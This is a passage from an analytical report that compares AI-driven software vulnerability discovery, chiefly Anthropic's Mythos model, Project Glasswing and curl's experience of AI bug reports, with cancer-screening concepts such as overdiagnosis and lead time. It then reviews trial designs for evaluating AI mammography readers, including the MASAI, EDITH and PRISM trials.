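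The most serious flaws are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to steal data or take control of a computer. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that one of them had found over 500 vulnerabilities that had gone undetected for decades despite expert review. In April it introduced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that this model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

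By October, Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)). The larger figure comes from a survey of some of the partners. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check what those companies found in their own code. The open-source findings are easier to assess because Anthropic publishes a running count and the maintainers, the programmers who look after each project, can say what they thought of the reports.

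### What reproducing a flaw proves

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reproduce each flaw themselves, so their 94.2% confirmation rate is better evidence than agreement with a panel's opinion. But they have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious, so the rate among the rest could be quite different. The reported total also includes 3,225 findings that went to maintainers without this check.

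A crash might have a different cause from the one the AI describes, so some tests include a negative control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities. The AI has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the fixed version.

Reproducing a flaw proves that it exists but not that the program has no others, so researchers can measure how often an AI's reports are right much more easily than its sensitivity. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that AI models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym to over 85% in little more than a year. But according to Epoch AI, the benchmark gives the models a description of each vulnerability. This is like telling a radiologist where the tumour is and asking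 her to prove it, so the 85% figure doesn't measure what share of unknown flaws a model would find.

We can estimate how many flaws remain unfound by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose one tool finds 60 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 appear in both sets. The second tool found a third of the first tool's flaws (20 of 60). If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are 40 × 3 = 120 in total. The two tools together have found 80, so 40 remain. The estimate will be too low if both tools tend to find the same easy flaws. Radiologists' shared mistakes cause the same problem in medicine.

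### Forty-one real faults and five vulnerabilities

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, which billions of people use without knowing it. In November 2026 it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends AI findings to projects without human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts. He is curl's lead maintainer.

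| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The AI was right 91% of the time that it had found a real fault, and 11% of the time that the fault was a vulnerability. The first figure is close to the outside firms' 94.2%, although the firms reviewed different findings. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

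Demonstration therefore removes most of the doubt about whether a fault exists, but people still have to judge how serious it is, and they often disagree with the AI. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

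The number of reports has become a problem in itself. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and in one stretch of October 2026 it received about ten a day (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). His *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes all the key maintainers as overloaded and announces that curl will handle minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Some maintainers have also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

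Stenberg is much more positive about Aisle, a company whose engineers use AI tools to examine curl's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he credits it with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and praises the skilled people who back up its findings. Human checking may explain much of the difference. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search and checks every finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

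Aisle's work also helps us judge an earlier test of Mythos. In May, Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found one vulnerability in curl. According to Garrity, three of the model's five reports were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Other AI tools had already scanned curl, and Epoch AI concluded that those tools had probably found whatever Mythos could have found.

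Curl still contained many flaws. In October it fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release, including one of high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021 (Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Aisle announced that its audit had found 18 of the vulnerabilities fixed in that release. If any of these flaws were already in the code that Mythos scanned, Mythos missed them, much as a radiologist can miss a tumour that later appears as an interval cancer. Researchers can usually work out when a flaw entered the code because projects record every change, whereas hospitals have no comparable record of when a tumour began.

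### A better detector or a bigger search?

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026, treating the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, which is good evidence of a real jump.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so people were also searching much harder. Similarly, a pathologist who cuts a thyroid into thinner slices will find more tumours with the same microscope.

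Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, but said that Mythos had not revealed entirely new kinds of vulnerability. The result shows that the software contained many flaws people had not found, but not that experts would have missed them if they had put the same effort into the same code.

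In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but nobody else can repeat the comparison until it publishes them.

According to Epoch AI, one practical advantage of Mythos is that it raises fewer false alarms, because it is good at exploiting flaws and can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs with it and considered its false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Fewer false alarms could matter more than finding extra flaws, since human checking limits how many get fixed.

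### Screening terms applied to code

Stenberg, Garrity and Anthropic do not compare software flaws with disease, so the parallels that follow are this report's interpretation of their evidence.

The closest match to overdiagnosis is a real flaw that nobody could ever exploit. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer will not fix it, for example because the program doesn't normally reach that part of the code. Like an overdiagnosed cancer, such a finding improves the accuracy figures without making anyone safer. Stenberg observes that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into.

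If someone else was about to find and fix a flaw, the AI provides only lead time. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have reported the 45 curl findings anyway. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

The number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger isn't evidence of lead time either. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the number shows that Anthropic had counted some flaws twice. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. That rise doesn't support VulnCheck's suggestion that other people were finding the same flaws first.

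Length bias appears when an AI scans old code for the first time. Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws a year that somebody fixes after about a month, and 10 that stay hidden for 20 years. On any given day the code contains about 8 short-lived flaws and 200 long-lived ones. About 96% of the flaws found by a perfect scan would be long-lived, although only 9% of the flaws introduced are. So we should expect many of an AI's first discoveries to be old. Their age shows that nobody had reported them, but experts may never have examined those lines closely.

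In cancer screening, slow-growing tumors are often less dangerous. Old flaws may also be less dangerous in code that hardly anyone uses, but an old flaw in widely used code can be as dangerous as a new one.

### Where the comparison fails

Fixing a software flaw usually takes much less work than treating a disease, because a surgeon has to operate on each patient, while a single patch protects everyone who installs it. A project could therefore reasonably fix many harmless flaws to be sure of fixing a dangerous one.

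Patching still takes time, and a patch can do harm. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and volunteers do much of this work. The one completely wrong report to curl recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

The larger difference is that software has attackers. Unlike a dormant tumour, a dormant flaw can become dangerous because someone has learned that it exists. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious one. A maintainer could therefore be right that a flaw is harmless on its own but wrong about its importance.

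We can adapt the earlier model of overdiagnosis to show why this matters. Suppose an AI does not report a particular flaw. Defenders would otherwise find it at a rate $a$ per year, attackers would find it at a rate $b$, and programmers would replace the code for other reasons at a rate $r$. The chance that attackers get there first is

$$\frac{b}{a+b+r}$$

With invented rates, and $r = 0.1$ throughout:

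| | Defenders find it first | Code replaced first | Attackers find it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.01$ | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Attackers become ten times faster | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both become ten times faster | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The first column corresponds to lead time and the second to overdiagnosis. In the first row, 97% of the flaws would never have helped an attacker, so reporting them looks nearly pointless. If attackers alone get better tools, a quarter of the same flaws become dangerous. An estimate of overdiagnosis in software can therefore go out of date as soon as a new model is released. Past experience may be a poor guide, since Epoch AI found that AI has become much better at exploiting flaws.

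Publishing a software flaw helps users protect themselves, but it also shows attackers where to look while some users have yet to install the patch. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Doctors do not face this choice, because reporting one patient's tumour does not make other patients' tumours more dangerous.

### What would count as a death avoided?

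The outcome closest to mortality would be the number of successful attacks, or the damage they cause. Patches are a surrogate endpoint. Anthropic considers them a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed findings, but acknowledges that a patch may not be widely installed.

Even patches are hard to count. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reports only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and calls this a staggering failure. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches. Maintainers also cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about, so a fairer denominator is the 5,087 reported findings, of which they had patched 12%. In May the figure was 6%, based on totals in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

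VulnCheck comes closer to measuring harm. It tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Most of the flaws may never have been dangerous, or maintainers may have patched the dangerous ones in time, so the figure doesn't show whether the programme succeeded.

Anthropic, Epoch AI and VulnCheck do not estimate how many attacks the discoveries prevented. Anthropic describes one partner bank where Mythos helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but the fraud involved a hacked email account and fake phone calls, so this case is not evidence that finding flaws in code prevents attacks.

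To measure that, researchers would need to count all attacks on the scanned projects, including those through flaws the AI missed, and compare them with attacks on similar projects it had not scanned. Many victims never discover or disclose an attack, so the count would be much less complete than a national register of deaths.

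## Evidence standards and quicker trial designs

A programmer can show that a software flaw is real by running the program, but doctors have no equally quick way to show that a detection helps a patient. Screening bodies have therefore written down what a test has to achieve before a health service offers it. In 1968 the World Health Organization published the best-known list, by Max Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. In shortened form, their ten criteria are:

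1. The condition is an important health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
4. The condition has a recognisable early stage.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. People find the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the condition develops from its early stage.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
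10. Screening continues over time instead of happening once.

Only the fifth and sixth criteria are about the test itself, so an AI could be far more accurate than any radiologist and still fail most of the others. REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer AI, currently falls short on the second, seventh and eighth, because doctors have no treatment for flagged people who have no visible tumour, do not know how many flagged people would develop cancer, and have not agreed what to do with them. The criteria are much easier to meet for an AI that reads mammograms, because the screening programme it joins already meets most of them.

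Wilson and Jungner did not specify how much evidence each criterion needs or ask for a randomised trial. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, has since added a requirement for high-quality trials showing that a programme reduces deaths or illness.

In 2001 Margaret Pepe and colleagues divided the development of a cancer test into five phases. They designed the phases for blood proteins and similar markers, but they suit AI equally well.

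| Phase | What researchers try to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some measurement differs between people with and without the disease | Searching CT scans for useful texture measurements |
| 2 | The test separates diagnosed patients from healthy people | The 2002 blood test for ovarian cancer |
| 3 | The test flags stored samples or scans from before diagnosis | REDMOD |
| 4 | The test finds disease in a screened population whose doctors act on the results | PRAIM |
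| 5 | Screening reduces deaths or other harm in the population | The National Lung Screening Trial |

Most published claims about AI detection are in phase 2 or 3. Goh, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, reviewed 20 papers from 2019 to 2023 and concluded that evaluations had focused on the AI's performance instead of patients' outcomes. Nearly all of those papers were reviews or opinion pieces, but newer research often measures only performance too. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which AI triage could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening, but the AI did not affect any woman's care. Breast screening is nevertheless ahead of other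 fields. The MASAI trial randomised women and counted interval cancers, which puts it between phases 4 and 5.

Two further sets of rules cover what researchers must report. STARD-AI, published in 2025, applies to studies of accuracy and includes items on where the data came from and how researchers divided them between training and testing. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, applies to randomised trials and requires researchers to state which version of the AI they used, how staff used its output, and what they learned from its errors. Both help readers spot a bad study, but a bad study can still meet every reporting rule.

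### Software that changes faster than a trial

Suppose a company releases a detector in 2027 and researchers immediately begin a trial that counts deaths. By the time they publish the result in 2042, the company has replaced the model perhaps fifteen times. A good result would support software that nobody sells any more, and the current version might work even if the trial failed. Treatment will have changed too, and many people in the control group may have had AI scans elsewhere. Even results on interval cancers take years. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026.

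This is a serious objection, but it applies to only part of what a mortality trial tests. The trial tests whether a detector finds certain tumours earlier, which depends on the software, and whether treating those tumours earlier prevents deaths, which depends on the disease and its treatment. The disease and its treatment usually change more slowly than the software. The National Lung Screening Trial used CT scanners from the early 2000s, and health services still rely on its result because newer scanners find the same kinds of tumour.

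Researchers can therefore save time by testing only what is new about a detector.

### Randomising only the disagreements

When an AI and a radiologist agree about a scan, the patient gets the same care whichever of them the doctors follow. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes a trial design that uses this fact. Everyone gets both tests, and only the patients whose results disagree are randomised to have their doctors follow one test or the other.

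As an example, suppose a hospital wants to add an AI to its radiologists. Of every 10,000 people scanned, the AI flags 200 whom the radiologists consider healthy. If doctors ignore those flags, 20 of the 200 will have late-stage cancer within five years, and if they act on them, 10 will. Another 80 late-stage cancers will appear among the other 9,800 people either way. We can use the formula for the size of a mortality trial, counting late-stage cancers instead of deaths:

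| | Randomise everyone | Randomise only people flagged by the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage cancers if doctors ignore the flags | 100 in 10,000 | 20 in 200 |
| Late-stage cancers if doctors act on the flags | 90 in 10,000 | 10 in 200 |
| Reduction | 10% | 50% |
| Late-stage cancers needed | 2,800 | 65 |
| People to randomise | 297,000 | 870 |
| People to scan | 297,000 | 44,000 |

The second trial needs about one-seventh as many scans. The 80 cancers that the AI cannot affect add random variation to the first trial and tell researchers nothing. The saving is roughly

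$$\frac{\text{outcomes among everyone}}{\text{outcomes among discordant cases}}$$

which is 95/15, or about 6, using the average of the two groups. It is large when most bad outcomes happen to people on whom the AI and the radiologists agree, and small when the AI's extra flags already include most of them.

Published examples show smaller savings. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* reports one in which the design was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial. *Researching New Methods of Screening for Adverse Pregnancy Outcome* describes a related design, in which researchers test every woman and then randomly decide, for each woman at high risk, whether her doctors treat her or never see the result. In the paper's example, this design cut the number of participants by 60%. The design also makes a failure easier to interpret, because researchers can judge the test and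 the treatment separately.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to leave a suspicious result alone. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* points out that staff who know about a disagreement may treat the patient differently, and that recruiting patients may be harder. A partial solution is to decide at random, before anyone reads a scan, whether doctors will see the AI's answer. Doctors would then not know which patients were discordant. Participants would still have to agree in advance that researchers might withhold a worrying result, and an ethics committee would be more likely to allow this for a vague risk score than for an obvious tumour.

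If the AI is meant to replace a radiologist, the trial also has to include scans that only the radiologist flagged and leave half of those patients without further tests, which would be much harder to justify.

The calculation also needs good guesses about accuracy, prevalence and the effect of treatment, according to *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*. If acting on the flags in the example prevented 5 late-stage cancers instead of 10, the trial would need about five times as many people. Because the AI and the radiologists work separately, the result would not show how radiologists behave when they can see the AI's answer.

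### Running both readers on every scan

Researchers who only want to know which reader finds more cancers do not need to randomise anyone. Suppose radiologists find 5 cancers per 1,000 women and an AI finds 6. A trial comparing two separate groups would need about 172,000 women to detect the difference. If both read the same mammograms, chance differences between groups no longer matter. About 16,000 women are then enough if the AI finds 1.5 cancers per 1,000 that the radiologists miss and misses 0.5 that they find.

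A cheaper version of this design gives each person one test, chosen at random, and uses the second only on people who test positive. According to *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, this version needs about twice as many people as the original. The larger trial can be worthwhile when the second test is expensive, but running software on an existing scan costs very little.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study, an AI acted as an independent third reader beside two radiologists. Researchers can use this design to quickly count the extra cancers an AI finds. But because doctors investigate everyone whom any reader flags, there is no comparison group in which those extra cancers go undetected, so researchers cannot tell how many would have caused harm.

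### Stored samples and old scans

Sasieni and Brentnall (2024), in *More efficient, smaller multicancer screening trials*, examine what researchers could gain by testing the control group's stored blood samples at the end of a trial such as NHS-Galleri. Researchers could then compare deaths only among people with positive samples, whose doctors knew the result in the screened group but not in the control group.

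Suppose 1,000 people in the control group die of cancer, 200 of them after a positive sample, and acting on positive results would prevent a fifth of those 200 deaths. Cancer deaths in the whole group would fall by only 4%, and a conventional trial would need about 18,800 deaths to detect that. A trial that compared only people with positive samples would need about 630 deaths among them, which corresponds to about 3,400 cancer deaths in total. Sasieni and Brentnall find that this design greatly reduces the number of deaths needed when only a small fraction of cancer deaths follow a positive sample.

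This comparison leaves out people who test negative. If some of them feel reassured, dismiss a symptom and die as a result, the trial will not count those deaths against the test. The samples also have to remain usable after storage.

Scans are easier to store than blood, and researchers can run every new version of an AI on them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used 2016 mammograms of 50,000 British women, so the researchers already had three years of follow-up. Another British study, listed on the trial register ISRCTN, counts a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirms it within 39 months. To count as healthy, she needs a second clear screen at least 31 months after the first.

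What later happened to the patient is a much better reference standard than another reading of the same image. But old scans can show only that the AI recognises cancers that later became dangerous, not that finding them sooner would have helped, because nobody acted on its flags when the scans were new. This is true even when the scans come from a trial that reduced deaths. Developers who keep adjusting their models to do well on the same archive will also get scores that are too high, so some of the scans need to be kept secret from them.

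### Carrying results over to a new version

Old scans are most useful for comparing a new version of an AI with one that researchers have already tested in a trial. In 2006 Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that evidence of accuracy can be enough when a new test detects the same disease as an established one. If the new test finds additional cases, researchers also need evidence that those patients benefit from treatment as much as patients whose disease the established test detects.

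Suppose a trial shows that version 1 of an AI saves lives. Version 2 finds 95 of the 100 cancers version 1 found, plus 30 others, and raises fewer false alarms. The trial is good evidence about the 95, but the other 30 need separate evidence, starting with their size, grade and growth rate. If they resemble the first 95, the benefit probably extends to them, though tumours that look alike can behave differently. If most are tiny and slow-growing, a trial that randomises only those cases would be a sensible next step.

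Small updates can add up. If each version finds 5% more cancers than the one before, the tenth update finds 63% more than the version in the trial. Almost two-fifths of the cancers it finds would then be ones that the trial never covered. Each new version should therefore be compared with the one in the trial, not with the version before it.

The cut-off matters as much as the version number, because the same software with a lower cut-off finds more disease and may find a different kind. In the British study of 50,000 women, the developer first used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose a cut-off for that centre.

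Some researchers let the software change during the study. The ScreenTrustCAD protocol, *Artificial intelligence in population-based breast cancer screening*, called for installing official updates as they appeared. This keeps the result current but makes it an average over several versions, so a bad update could go unnoticed.

### EDITH

Britain's EDITH trial is testing how AI should fit into an existing screening programme. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the researchers plan to randomise whole clinic days at about 30 centres, so that everyone screened on the same day gets the same kind of reading:

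- Two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One expert reads each mammogram and the AI then looks for cancers the expert missed, in place of a second reader.
- The AI reads first. One expert reads the mammograms it considers low-risk and two read the rest. Those it scores very high always go to a further expert or panel.

The trial has two main outcomes, cancer detection and recall. The researchers will regard detecting one additional cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They will also record the size, type and grade of the cancers, interval cancers within three years, and what the next screen finds.

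Researchers will do the main analysis before they know the number of interval cancers, so at first they will not be able to tell useful detections from overdiagnosis. A favourable result could persuade the NHS to adopt AI at that point. If AI then helped read the control group's next mammograms, the later comparison could hide overdiagnosis, as it could in MASAI.

The later results should be more informative than MASAI's because the trial is larger and British women wait three years between screens, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear. If 3 in every 1,000 women develop an interval cancer, each group of 220,000 would have about 660 cases, enough to detect a reduction of about 15%. The trial could still miss a 12% reduction, the size observed in MASAI.

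EDITH's registry entry lists no outcome for deaths, and the trial would be too small to measure an effect on them. In *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) gives an estimate that British screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among 2.1 million women screened. At that rate, screening 220,000 women prevents about 136 deaths. If AI increased the benefit by a tenth, it would prevent 14 more. Breast cancer might kill over 1,000 women in each group within ten years, so a difference of 14 would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

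EDITH partly addresses the problem of changing software. Each centre will use one AI tool, chosen at random, and the researchers will later compare the companies' systems on the same mammograms. Other researchers will be able to request these images and could use them to test future versions of the software.

### PRISM

The American trial, PRISM, covers about 400,000 screening examinations at six health systems. *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* lists a start date of October 2025, with the main data due in March 2028 and the trial ending in March 2030. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so PRISM tests whether AI helps a single reader, not whether it can replace a second one. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the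 software as Transpara, which MASAI also used.

A computer switches the AI on or off at random for each examination, within minutes of the scan. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, radiologists learn whether the AI is on only when they open the images, so they cannot choose it for particular women, as they could in PRAIM. Each radiologist reads some examinations with the AI and others without it, which removes differences in skill between the groups. But if radiologists lose skill by using AI, as doctors may in colonoscopy, the trial will make the AI look better than it is.

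The main outcomes are again detection and recall. An earlier registry entry, MedPath's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Breast Cancer Screening*, allows recall to be up to 1.5 percentage points higher with AI once radiologists are used to it. That margin is 15 more women recalled per 1,000, over seven times EDITH's, although American radiologists already recall far more women.

PRISM will count cancers that appear within a year of a clear mammogram. If the rate is 0.8 per 1,000 examinations, each group would have about 160 such cancers, and the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 29% or larger.

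Women who return in the second year are randomised again, so many will have AI one year and not the next. This rules out a clean comparison of deaths between women who always had AI and women who never did, but it allows a check on overdiagnosis. Among women whose second mammogram is due to be read without AI, researchers can compare those who had AI in the first year with those who did not. If the AI only found cancers earlier, the total number of cancers found in the group without first-year AI should begin to catch up. One year is short for slow-growing cancers, so a remaining gap would not prove overdiagnosis.

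### The case for not waiting

People who want faster adoption argue that patients can also die while waiting for proof, especially when a test is cheap and the disease is deadly. Suppose a new test has a 30% chance of preventing 500 deaths a year, and a 70% chance of preventing none and leading to unnecessary procedures that kill 50 people a year. Using it for ten years without waiting for a trial would, on average, prevent 1,500 deaths and cause 350. If the test had only a 5% chance of working, using it would prevent an average of 250 deaths and cause 475.

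The argument therefore depends on how likely the test is to work, and the history of screening is a reason for caution. A cheap test can also lead to expensive and dangerous follow-up, as thyroid scans did in South Korea. If every hospital adopts a test at once, researchers have no comparison group to show them whether it was a mistake. When a health service cannot supply everyone immediately, it can choose at random which regions go first. This delays access very little and gives researchers a fair comparison.

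The case for adoption is stronger when an AI replaces one reader in a programme that already works. Trials have shown that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, so the AI only has to preserve that benefit. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British modelling study, found AI-based screening highly cost-effective. One reader of cardiologist Eric Topol's newsletter wrote that keeping AI as an optional extra after the MASAI trial looks like "institutional inertia".

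Joann Elmore, one of PRISM's leaders, disagreed in a comment on the same article. She pointed out that Swedish screening has two readers per exam, low recall rates and mostly two-dimensional mammograms, while American clinics usually have one reader, more false alarms and three-dimensional images. She also cited the failure of computer-aided detection, which, according to UCLA Radiology, over 90% of American centres were using by 2016.

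Her objection is strongest for clinics unlike those in MASAI. The Swedish evidence is already good enough for a programme with two readers to replace one of them in many cases, provided that somebody keeps counting interval cancers. But radiologists in MASAI also found 29% more cancers with AI, and the old mammography trials cannot show whether finding these extra cancers helps. A programme that only wanted to save labour could raise the AI's cut-off until it found about the same cancers as two radiologists. It would then need much less new evidence, but it could no longer claim to find cancers that experts miss.
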